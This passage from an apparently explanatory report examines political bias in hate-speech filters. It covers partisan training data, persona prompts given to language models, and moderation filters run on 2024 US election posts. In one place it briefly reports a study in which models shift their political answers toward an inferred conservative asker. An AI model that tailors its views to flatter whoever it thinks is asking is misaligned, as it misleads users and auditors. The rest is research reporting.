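An F1 score also doesn't show which errors a filter makes. Suppose a test has 1,000 offensive tweets and 2,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 700 of the offensive tweets and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones has an F1 score of 78.7% for the offensive class. A filter that catches 900 and wrongly flags 387 has the same score. The first filter leaves more abuse online, while the second wrongly flags almost a fifth of the harmless tweets. Wich and colleagues did not report which kind of error lowered the right-wing score, or give false positive rates by the speaker's political side.

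### "Gutmenschen" and "Merkel"

The team examined two tweets on which the filters disagreed, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a score. They applied it to one filter of each kind, both trained with all the inoffensive tweets replaced.

One tweet, labelled offensive, says that all "Gutmenschen" will of course say yes, because they know it won't happen. The word means something like "do-gooders" and is used mostly by people on the radical right to disparage their opponents. The other tweet, labelled inoffensive, says that Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, would have been history long ago if the people ("das Volk") could elect the chancellor directly.

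| | Left-wing filter | Neutral filter | Right-wing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the "Gutmenschen" tweet (offensive) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Contribution of "Gutmenschen" | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Score of the "Merkel" tweet (inoffensive) | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Contribution of "Merkel" | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Contribution of "Volk" | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the right-wing filter misses the insult and the left-wing filter flags the complaint about Merkel. Each filter seems to have given lower scores to words that were common among its own harmless examples. "Merkel" and "Volk" were relatively frequent in the right-wing tweets. "Kanzler" (chancellor) did not appear in the left-wing tweets, and it raised the left-wing filter's score by a further 0.08. Wrongly flagging complaints about Merkel would matter during an election campaign, when many people write that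 they want the head of government gone.

But word counts explain only part of the difference. "Gutmensch" and its variants appeared 38 times in the left-wing tweets, 39 times in the neutral ones and 54 times in the right-wing ones. In a naive Bayes filter like the one in the "Harbour First" example, going from 39 harmless uses to 54 would lower the tweet's score from 0.53 to about 0.45, still far above 0.09. The team's neural network also uses the surrounding words, and because the team examined only one filter of each kind, some of the difference may be due to chance in training. The team picked the tweets from among the filters' mistakes, so the tweets illustrate how such errors arise but not how often they occur.

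### Were the harmless tweets harmless?

Wich and colleagues left the partisan tweets unlabelled, assuming that any tweet still online was acceptable at least to the network in which it circulated. They reasoned that members who objected could have reported it and Twitter could have deleted it. They conceded that a tweet might break Twitter's rules and stay online because only people who agreed with it had seen it.

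Some of the tweets treated as harmless were probably abusive, because the networks were built around accounts that included extremists. A filter trained on these tweets would learn to accept that abuse, and flagging similar tweets in the test would count as an error. If the right-wing sample contained more hidden abuse than the left-wing one, faulty labels alone could have lowered its F1 score.

Wich and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that all the filters were trained on the same offensive tweets, and that the team built the neutral baseline in the same way as the partisan samples. This answers doubts about how well annotators had labelled the offensive half, but not the concern that hidden abuse could differ between the three harmless halves.

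Wich and colleagues warned that the offensive half of the data could also skew the comparison. If right-wing abuse dominates GermEval's offensive tweets, a filter will struggle to separate them from harmless right-wing tweets, which share much of their vocabulary. Left-wing tweets would be easier to separate even if the left-wing and right-wing samples were equally hateful. The team declined to conclude that right-wing text does more damage than left-wing text because they lacked details of what the offensive tweets contained.

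The warning is plausible, though nobody has confirmed it for GermEval. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* reports that dataset makers had sampled more from far-right than from far-left communities, and that most filters therefore learn right-wing styles of speech along with hate. Such a filter would tend to flag harmless right-wing posts and miss left-wing abuse.

Wich and colleagues recommend that dataset makers use a politically balanced set of sources, and also suggest filters that users could choose to suit their own views. An experiment that Garg and colleagues describe gives some support to the advice about sources. Other things being equal, the source of the text affected the quality of a toxic-speech dataset more than the sampling method did.

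### Partisan text without labels

Feng and colleagues introduced the politics at an earlier stage. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained in two steps. In pretraining, it learns to fill in words hidden from a large amount of text. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task, such as detecting hate speech, from labelled examples. The team added a round of pretraining on partisan text between these steps.

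Researchers made four versions of a language model for hate-speech tests, each trained on one source: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, or posts from right-leaning ones. The left-leaning Reddit collection had about 800,000 posts and the right-leaning one about 930,000. Before training, the team removed text that an existing hate-speech filter had flagged, to avoid creating hateful models. If that filter was skewed, it may have removed more text from one side than from the other.

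The team used the Political Compass test to check that the extra training had changed the model's political leanings. The test scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, or from moderately conservative to moderately liberal. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text moved the model's social score by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. Training for longer and on more text did not push the scores to the extremes.

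The team then fine-tuned every version in the same way on 76,736 labelled examples and tested them all on the same 63,952 other examples. This avoids two weaknesses of the German experiment, because the filters shared one test and the team did not have to assume that partisan text was harmless.

The overall scores barely changed. Balanced accuracy was 88.74% for the original RoBERTa and between 88.34% and 88.78% for the four partisan versions. F1 varied a little more, from 80.19% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts to 81.77% for the one trained on left-leaning posts, compared with 81.15% for the original. A company that compared only these figures would have had little reason to check the text the model was trained on.

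### Accuracy by target

Larger differences appeared when Feng and colleagues divided the test examples by the group concerned. They do not name the measure in this breakdown, but plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, fits their separate figures for precision and recall. They don't report false positive rates either, but a reader can calculate them. If p is the base rate for a group, then:

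1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

For posts about Black people, the filter trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had an accuracy of 88.03%, a recall of 87.39% and a precision of 76.37%. These figures give p = 0.1197 ÷ (0.1261 + 0.2704), or about 30%, which is also the hateful share of the whole dataset. Putting p into the earlier equation gives a false positive rate of 11.7%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all four filters and four of the ten groups.

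| Group and measure | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people: accuracy | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 84.7% | 87.0% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 7.8% | 8.9% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| White people: accuracy | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Recall | 72.2% | 75.9% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 7.6% | 10.8% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
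| Christians: accuracy | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Recall | 74.1% | 74.1% | 81.7% | 79.4% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 6.6% | 6.8% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Men: accuracy | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| Recall | 70.9% | 73.9% | 76.6% | 71.5% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | 8.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The accuracy figures for Black and white people fit this conclusion. For Christians, only the right-news filter fits the pattern, since right-leaning Reddit posts gave no advantage over left-leaning text. For men, the right-news filter was the most accurate of the four and the right-Reddit filter was the least accurate.

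The right-Reddit filter caught a larger share of the attacks on Black people than any other filter, so the recall figures don't support the idea that right-leaning text teaches a filter to tolerate racism. It had the lowest accuracy because it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless posts about Black people, compared with 8% for the left-news filter. Those errors would affect the people who write such posts, many of whom are presumably Black themselves. Likewise, the left-Reddit filter caught the most attacks on white people but also wrongly flagged more harmless posts about them than any other filter. Protection was most clearly unequal for Christians, with the right-news filter catching 82% of attacks on them and both left-leaning filters catching 74%.

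Recall across all the attacks on Asian people was between 87% and 88% for all four filters, but single posts can be misleading. In one of the team's own examples, both right-leaning filters missed a post complaining about "race mixing" with Asians that both left-leaning filters caught.

The differences between filters are also modest. Accuracy differed between the best and worst filters by about 2 percentage points for Black people, white people and Christians, and by about 3 for men. The overall scores had margins of a few tenths of a point. The team gave no margins for individual groups, whose scores are less certain because they are based on fewer examples.

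Feng and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more sensitive to hate from political perspectives unlike its own. Their hate-speech data cannot confirm this because the results are broken down by target, not by the author's politics. In a separate misinformation test, which grouped statements by news outlet, models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets, and vice versa. It is unknown whether the same holds for hate speech. The hate-speech experiment gives no false positive rate for either party's supporters, and none of its ten target groups is a party or its voters.

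### Before and after January 20, 2017

Feng and colleagues also split their partisan text at January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate models on the earlier and later halves. In most cases, the model trained on the later text ended up further from the centre of the Political Compass. In one of the exceptions, later posts from right-leaning Reddit forums made RoBERTa more left-wing on economics than earlier posts did.

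The team reads the general trend as a sign that language models pick up growing polarisation in news and social media. If so, text from politically heated periods could give a model a stronger leaning than text from calmer ones. But the team compared only the models' answers to political statements. It did not fine-tune the earlier and later models to detect hate speech, so nobody knows whether the date of the text would affect their errors in that task.

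The dividing date also doesn't separate campaigns from other times. Any posts from the 2016 presidential campaign fall into the earlier, supposedly calmer period, because that campaign ended ten weeks before the inauguration. The later period is also larger. The left-leaning Reddit collection has about 238,000 posts from before the date and 558,000 from after it, so the later models may have shifted further partly because they were trained on more text.

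A score further from the centre may not mean a stronger political leaning. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which gave the Political Compass to eight newer models under hundreds of variations in wording and format, concluded that a single run of the test is unreliable. It found that inconsistent answers can produce scores near the centre, so a model's score may move outwards simply because its answers become more consistent. A model that chose "strongly disagree" every time would land more than 4 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale. Feng and colleagues did try several wordings of the questions and described the answers as moderately stable.

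Other researchers have tested how the date of training text affects hate-speech detection, without comparing political sides. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), hate-speech detection lost more performance than any other task studied when the test posts came from outside the training period. Part of the loss came from a change in the share of hateful posts. When the researchers gave both training sets the same share, the loss shrank but did not disappear.

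The German experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an election campaign either, because it compared political networks rather than time periods. Wich and colleagues gathered the partisan tweets over three weeks in early 2020, and some of them were users' older posts.

### Old models and missing replications

Both experiments used models that are small and dated by the standards of 2026. Each German filter learned the meaning of every word from about 10,000 training tweets, so a model that had never seen "Kanzler" in a harmless tweet had no other evidence that the word could be harmless. A modern language model has been trained on many ordinary sentences containing the word, so a skewed set of harmless examples would probably affect it less. Fewer than a million Reddit posts would also make up a much smaller share of such a model's training text. The results are still relevant, because companies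 such as OpenAI still use small classifiers to decide which posts a larger model sees.

No team appears to have repeated either experiment with a current model in 2025 or 2026. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) provides a partial check. It included POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra pretraining on political news; Feng and colleagues took their news articles from the collection also called POLITICS. In several tests, the POLITICS model did no better than the original RoBERTa, and it sometimes did worse. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding of a small overall effect, but the comparison did not test left-leaning text against right-leaning text.

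*Navigating the digital spectrum* reused the ten target groups from Feng and colleagues' hate-speech data but didn't retrain any models. Its eight models, from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, were asked whether each text was hateful. On average, they separated hateful from harmless posts best when the target was LGBTQ+ people (an AUC of 0.69) or Christians (0.67), and worst when it was women (0.57) or Black people (0.58). Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned filters, except the right-news one, were more accurate on posts about Black people than on posts about Christians. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the different order suggests that the groups a filter judges badly depend on the model and its fine-tuning as well as on the politics of its training text.

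Much recent work assigns a model a political role in its instructions, which takes far less computation than retraining it. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) tested whether such roles could substitute for partisan pretraining, and found that a role's political position was only weakly related to how the model classified memes.

In the closest recent experiment that did retrain models, Pofcher and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on each political group's labels. The comments stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test the effect of partisan text. The team also compared the annotators' labels with those of language models that hadn't been fine-tuned this way. These models matched Democrats and independents about equally well, and Republicans less well on every measure. Since they hadn't been trained on any party's labels, the skew could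 have come from their pretraining text or from their developers' later training.

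## Tests of large language models given political roles

A company that uses a language model as a hate-speech filter can change the filter's political slant without retraining the model. The model receives a prompt (a written instruction) with each post, and anyone who can edit the prompt can change how the model judges posts. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with a particular character or political view, such as a lifelong Harbour supporter.

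Some researchers use personas to get more varied labels from one model. Personas would also be a cheap way to build the filters Wich and colleagues proposed, which users could choose to suit their own views. But they make audits less dependable, because a platform could make the results obsolete by editing its prompt the day after.

### Placing 200,000 characters on the Political Compass

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues gave political roles to six openly available models and asked them to judge hateful posts and memes. The roles came from PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Each model first took the Political Compass test as each character, which gave the character an economic and a social score. The same character can therefore have different scores with different models.

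For each model, the team then picked two sets of 400 extreme characters. One set had 100 from each corner of the Compass: authoritarian left, authoritarian right, libertarian left and libertarian right. The other set, which the team used for attacks on political groups, had the 200 characters with the most left-wing economic scores and the 200 with the most right-wing ones, whatever their social scores.

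Some of the descriptions are plainly political, such as one of a socialist who argues against free trade, but others are not. The team's examples of the libertarian left include a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball, and its examples of the libertarian right include a department head who doubts that e-learning works.

The prompt required the model to "embody" the character, reflect the person's likely "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level", and judge whether that person would consider the text hate speech. It did not define hate speech. The models were therefore predicting a partisan's reaction rather than applying a platform's policy.

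### Similar accuracy, different errors

On 10,000 posts about identity groups such as women, Muslims and Black people, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% of the time on average with one. (The number in the name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

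The political role changed the kind of errors the model made. In libertarian-left roles, it caught 83.5% of the hateful posts, compared with 73.8% in authoritarian-right roles. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless posts in libertarian-left roles and 20% in authoritarian-right roles. Most of the posts were harmless, so the extra false flags roughly offset the extra hateful posts caught, and accuracy barely changed.

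The partisan effect was much larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share of these posts that each model flagged in left-wing and right-wing roles.

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Qwen 32B, left | Qwen 32B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 37.3% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
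| Communists | 65.0% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 39.0% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 48.4% | 35.1% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 43.4% | 50.9% | 53.9% | 61.6% |

In the two larger models, personas flagged more of the attacks on their own side than opposing personas did. Civelli and colleagues call this defensive bias. The smallest model instead flagged more of everything, including attacks on Republicans, when given left-wing roles.

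The team summarises each comparison with an odds ratio. For attacks on liberals, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% and missed 30.4% in left-wing roles, so the odds of a flag were 69.6 ÷ 30.4, or 2.29. In right-wing roles they were 51.0 ÷ 49.0, or 1.04. The odds ratio is therefore 2.29 ÷ 1.04, or 2.2. A value above 1 means the left-wing roles produced more flags, and a value below 1 means the right-wing roles did. For attacks on right-wingers the odds ratio is 0.54. The odds ratio of 2.2 is larger than the ratio of the flag rates, since 69.6% is only about 1.4 times 51.0%.

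Odds ratios also help to separate partisanship from general strictness. If a left-wing role simply made a model stricter, the odds ratio would be about the same for posts attacking liberals as for posts attacking right-wingers, and dividing the first by the second would give about 1. The result is 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, so its left-wing roles mostly made it stricter, but 2.5 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B.

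Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, concluded in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that larger models tend to take on an ideology instead of smoothing it out. The evidence for an effect of size is thin because only three of the six models judged the political posts, and one of those has a different design from the other two, a difference noted in the paper. Comparing the two Llama models is fairer, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

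The number of posts about the right is also small. In right-wing roles, Qwen2.5-32B flagged 35% to 44% of the attacks on each left-wing group, 50% to 51% of those on each right-wing group, and 39.6% of all 688 posts. The overall rate could be that low only if fewer than about 30% of the posts (roughly 200) attacked the right, and these were divided among three groups. Having 200 characters judge each post makes the averages steadier but doesn't make up for a narrow choice of posts.

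### A wider range of prompts

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues found weaker effects in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They tested their eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in six conditions: with no persona, with a centrist persona, and with a persona for each corner of the Compass. Some personas were short labels, and others described a person's economic and social principles in several sentences.

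A model may respond to the exact wording of a prompt as well as to the role itself. To separate the two effects, the team drew 300 prompt configurations for each model and condition, varying the wording of the persona and instructions, the background text, and the target group. The posts came from the same collection as Civelli and colleagues' 10,000, balanced to 666 hateful and 666 harmless posts per identity group. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the answer "hate" instead of collecting written verdicts.

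The researchers measured each factor's influence as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The political role and its wording accounted for at most 0.13. The phrasing of the instructions accounted for 0.22 in the smallest Gemma model and between 0.06 and 0.10 in the other seven models. Rephrasing the instructions could therefore matter about as much as changing the political role and its wording.

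Model size affected accuracy more clearly. The largest Gemma model had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the target group, while the smallest had one between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance. Debevc and colleagues also describe persona effects as modest compared with the differences in AUC between target groups. That comparison is loose because shifts in probability and gaps in AUC are different quantities. A shift of 0.13 in probability could also push many borderline posts across a threshold.

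### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies' results on posts about identity groups are broadly consistent. Llama-3.1-70B flagged between 31.5% and 36.7% of Civelli and colleagues' general posts, depending on the corner its role came from. Those four rates have a standard deviation of about 0.02, well below the maximum of 0.13 that Debevc and colleagues report. The first figure is based on the share of posts flagged and the second on an average probability, but both suggest that political roles change judgements of racist or sexist posts only moderately.

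The large partisan gaps appeared only when the posts attacked political groups. Llama-3.1-70B's personas also disagreed much more about those posts. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.58 between personas on the same side and 0.41 between personas on opposite sides. On the general posts, it was 0.88 within corners and 0.84 across corners. Debevc and colleagues did not test posts with political targets, so their results can't rule out defensive bias.

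Their other experiment suggests that the effect of a political role depends on the subject. They asked the same models whether each of 30 debate topics, such as voter photo ID and trade-union bargaining, expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian roles each lowered accuracy by about 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist role lowered it by about 3. Thirty topics is a small sample, but the same kinds of role clearly affected these judgements.

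Personas may change verdicts on attacks against political groups partly because models have no settled standard for such attacks, and a persona can more easily change a verdict when the model would otherwise be undecided. Across the seven systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested without personas, the same hateful phrases scored 0.557 on average when aimed at ideological groups, compared with 0.786 for race and 0.822 for sexual orientation. The scores for ideological groups also varied more.

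Debevc and colleagues pooled the scores for all ten groups, which could also hide defensive bias. If a test contained equal numbers of attacks on liberals and right-wingers, and Llama-3.1-70B flagged them at the rates in the table, its left-wing roles would flag 66.4% overall and its right-wing roles 63.5%. Pooling would reduce gaps of 18.6 points in one direction and 12.8 points in the other to a single gap of 2.9 points.

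The choice of personas explains less. Civelli and colleagues selected extreme characters, which should make effects larger, but personas from the corners of the Political Compass barely changed the verdicts on identity posts. Debevc and colleagues' personas were also strong. On the Compass's economic scale, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a persona, 6.94 as a free-marketeer and −7.42 as a Marxist. Their authoritarian-left persona partly failed. Excluding the smallest Gemma model, it moved 74% of economic answers to the left but only 48% of social answers towards authority, about as many as chance would produce.

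The prompt is harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between the studies. Civelli and colleagues told the models to reflect a character's biases, which invites partisanship, and they used one fixed prompt for each dataset. A similar instruction produced only small effects on identity posts, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation, but it may have enlarged the gaps on political posts. Running the 688 posts with many prompts, including some that give the models a written policy to apply, would measure any such effect. Until someone does this, the type of target is the best-supported explanation.

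### What the Political Compass measures

Both studies use the Political Compass Test to define left and right, and its scores depend heavily on how researchers administer it. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that the phrasing of the prompt and further training can each change a model's score significantly. Training on political text did not shift the scores any differently from training on neutral text. They note that reading mathematical formulae would not change a person's politics, so they doubt that the test measures political bias in models.

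The test's owners don't publish the scoring rule, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. This imbalance adds to the problem because each economic statement carries more weight, and random answers would produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

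Civelli and colleagues chose their personas by taking the most extreme 0.1% of 200,000 characters at each end, which favours characters whose scores are extreme by chance. This may be how the sports fan got into the sample. If a model answered at random for every character, about 200 would score above 6 on the economic scale and another 200 below −6, though the models were certainly not answering at random. Misplaced characters would tend to make the measured gap too small, just as an audit of real speakers understates a gap when it puts authors on the wrong side. If a tenth of the characters on each side were misplaced, the true gap for attacks on liberals would be about 23 points instead of 18.6.

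The centre of the Political Compass does not represent the average voter. Debevc and colleagues point out that the test dates from 2001, its statements have apparently changed little since, and countries differ in what counts as moderate. Changing only the language of the questions often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), by much of the same team as the persona study, defends the Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on other political tests, but accepts that fixed answers can't fully capture a political view. The defence is reasonable for sorting personas into broad camps, but weaker for measuring how far left or right a model stands. Compass scores also don't show which posts a filter will flag.

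### The missing harmless posts

Annotators had labelled all 688 political posts hateful, so every flag counted as correct and nobody can calculate a false positive rate. When given right-wing roles, Llama-3.1-70B caught 75.9% of the attacks on right-wingers. It may have recognised abuse that it missed in left-wing roles, or it may have flagged almost anything critical of the right. The published figures would be the same if, for example, the model also flagged 10% of fair criticism of right-wingers when given left-wing roles and 40% when given right-wing ones. In that case, using right-wing roles would protect right-wingers from abuse but also silence many of their critics.

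A better test would pair each attack with a harmless criticism of the same group. The harmless sentences in Fasching and Lelkes' test partly serve this purpose. For positive sentences without slurs, most of the seven systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Google's Perspective API averaged around 0.1. The systems disagreed most about praise for "alt-right members", which Mistral's service scored at 0.957 and GPT-4o at 0.000. A filter can evidently treat the name of a political group as hateful on its own. However, simple praise is much easier to recognise as harmless than the angry criticism common in election campaigns.

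### Models without a persona

How a model behaves when playing an extreme character does not show how it behaves by default. Civelli and colleagues reported results without personas for the general posts and the memes, but not for the 688 political ones, so it is unknown whether Llama-3.1-70B would flag closer to 51% or 70% of the attacks on liberals without a persona.

Two studies found that models lean left when they are not assigned a role. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and found centre-left tendencies and a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties. These findings held when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet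 4.5. Their average Compass scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

Even this default depends on context. When the prompt described the person asking as a conservative Republican, the models' answers to opinion-survey questions moved to the right, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved most. Neither study tested moderation. A model that leans left in a questionnaire might also protect the left more when it filters posts, as models given left-wing personas did, but this is a guess.

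Debevc and colleagues ran hate-speech tests without personas. The table gives the recall of two of their models and the false positive rates implied by the models' precision.

| Group concerned | Gemma 3 27B: recall | Gemma 3 27B: false positive rate (calculated) | Qwen 3 14B: recall | Qwen 3 14B: false positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 96% | 67% | 70% | 30% |
| Black people | 80% | 63% | 52% | 33% |
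| White people | 69% | 52% | 44% | 27% |
| Women | 59% | 46% | 42% | 29% |
| Christians | 60% | 25% | 35% | 14% |

Gemma 3 27B flagged nearly all the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, but also about two-thirds of the harmless ones. It flagged a much smaller share of posts about Christians, both hateful and harmless. Its AUC was almost the same for the two groups (0.74 and 0.75), so AUC alone would not have revealed the difference. These gaps between groups are much larger than the gaps between Civelli and colleagues' corner personas on identity posts. However, they concern the people discussed in a post, so they don't show how a filter treats either party's supporters.

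How a question is asked also strongly affects newer models' answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, researchers had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration without giving it a persona. When they asked for a single overall judgement, the model labelled 30.2% of the comments as hostile to immigrants. The share fell to 21.8% when they asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed the groups negatively.

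That change was not openly political, but it moved the flag rate more than switching Llama-3.1-70B between opposite corners of the Compass did on general posts. It could still have political consequences. With the two questions, GPT-5.2 made false positives and false negatives in about the same balance as human annotators, but the other versions the researchers tried flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Such errors would mainly affect people who want less immigration.

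## What filters flag when run on political posts

Around the 2024 US presidential election, right-leaning posts on X were slightly more likely than left-leaning ones to trigger OpenAI's moderation filter. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions*, ran the filter on a stored collection of 726,566 original posts from October 21 to November 24, 2024. It flagged 21.4% of the right-leaning posts, 18.9% of the left-leaning ones and 4.0% of the neutral ones. Nobody judged whether the flagged posts were abusive, so the 2.5-point gap between right and left could reflect differences in the posts, bias in the filter or both.

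### Flags by issue

The team counted a post as toxic if the filter flagged it in any category. The filter flagged 11.8% of all posts for harassment, 4.5% for violence and 1.8% for hate, so most of the flags concern insults and violent language rather than hate speech. A language model sorted the posts by campaign issue, and the table shows the share flagged on each side for nine issues.

| Issue | Posts | Left-leaning, flagged | Right-leaning, flagged |
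|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 3,111 | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Racial and gender inequality | 20,665 | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Immigration | 30,919 | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Abortion | 5,319 | 17.5% | 34.0% |
| Foreign policy | 102,068 | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Democracy | 209,497 | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| Healthcare and welfare | 17,459 | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Climate change | 5,965 | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Economy | 38,767 | 9.4% | 8.8% |

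On immigration, the filter flagged right-leaning posts twice as often as left-leaning ones, while on the economy it flagged slightly more left-leaning posts. The overall gap is small partly because most posts with an identified issue were about democracy or foreign policy, where the filter flagged the two sides at similar rates.

Many flags on posts about violent crime may be mistakes. The filter flagged more than half of these posts, but gave the flagged ones fairly low scores. Cao and colleagues suspect that much of this text described violence without threatening anyone. If one party's supporters campaign on crime and write about murders more often, a filter that treats descriptions of violence as threats will flag more of their posts.

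### How the study assigned sides

A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, labelled each post as left, right or neutral from its text alone, classing 49.7% as right-leaning and 17.1% as left-leaning. Three people labelled a random sample of 100 posts, and the model's F1 score against their majority label was 0.80. The team seems to have used the same 100 posts to refine the model's instructions, so the model may do worse on the rest.

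A larger problem is that an insult is evidence of a writer's politics. A model would probably label a post that says only "Meadow's leader is a crook" as pro-Harbour because of the insult, and the filter might flag it for the same reason. In this study, "right-leaning posts" therefore partly means "posts that attack Democrats", which mixes the writer's side with the target's side. The method also helps explain the low rate for neutral posts, since an insult to a candidate would usually move a post out of the neutral group.

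### A second filter, and the replies

Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, applied Google's Perspective API to the same collection of election posts. They scored 261,501 original posts and about 2.4 million direct replies from May to November 2024. Perspective measures toxicity, which includes rudeness as well as hate. The median score was 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.129 for Democratic-leaning ones.

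The difference was statistically significant, but with this many posts almost any difference would be. The team also reported Cliff's delta, the chance that a random Republican post outscores a random Democratic one, minus the chance of the reverse. It was 0.014, which means that if there were no ties, the Republican post would have the higher score only 50.7% of the time.

The order changed when people replied to the other party. Democrats' replies to Republican posts had a median score of 0.263, compared with 0.237 for Republicans' replies to Democratic posts. Replies to the writer's own side scored about 0.16 for both parties. Democratic posts still attracted slightly more toxic replies overall, because Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote only 29% of the replies to Republican posts. Which party appears more toxic could therefore depend on whether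 a study measures original posts or cross-party replies. Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis of nine countries that found no consistent difference between left and right.

This study used GPT-4o-mini to label posts and replies by political side, and compared its labels with two people's labels for 384 posts and 384 replies. The instructions for replies listed anger at Democrats as a sign that the author was a Republican, and vice versa. Some of the extra toxicity in cross-party replies may therefore come from this labeling method. The team reduced the problem by giving each author the label that most of their replies had received, but an author whose only reply was angry would still get a label based on that anger.

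### Fifteen public figures

Researchers can avoid guessing authors' politics by studying people whose politics are well known. *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning* (Yuan and Rizoiu, 2022) introduced PubFigs, a dataset of 305,235 tweets by 15 American public figures. The researchers trained one model on eight existing hate-speech datasets to teach it a broader idea of hate than any single dataset contains. *New machine learning model finds hate tweeting mainly originates from right-leaning figures* (Dolan, 2024) gives the results of the study's later journal version. Right-leaning figures wrote 1,094 of the 1,133 tweets classed as hate speech and 5,029 of the 5,299 classed as abusive.

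These are shares of the flagged tweets, not flag rates. Calculating those would also require each side's total number of tweets. The two sides would have equal flag rates for hate speech only if the right-leaning figures had written 28 times as many tweets as the other side, which is unlikely.

The choice of people matters more. Yuan and Rizoiu picked figures for their perceived politics and media presence, to cover a range of personalities. The right-leaning group includes Alex Jones, a far-right conspiracy theorist, and Ann Coulter, a commentator known for provocation. The left-leaning group includes Barack and Michelle Obama. A different 15 people could give a very different result, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary voters on either side.

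The training data may also have made right-wing hate easier to detect and harmless right-wing posts more likely to be wrongly flagged. Three of the eight datasets came from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum; Gab, a social network with a largely far-right user base; and comment threads on Fox News. A fourth drew on Reddit forums, including one for Trump supporters, and the other four came from Twitter.

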